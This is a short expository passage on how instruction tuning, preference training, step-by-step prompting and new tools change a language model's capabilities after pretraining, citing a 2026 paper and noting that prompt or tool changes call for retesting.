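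Some abilities appear only after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions or match human preferences can change its task performance substantially without further pretraining. A developer can monitor this training because the weights still change step by step. But prompting a model to reason in steps, or connecting it to a new tool, changes what it can do without changing its weights. There is no training trajectory to monitor, so the developer has to test the model again with the new prompt or tool.
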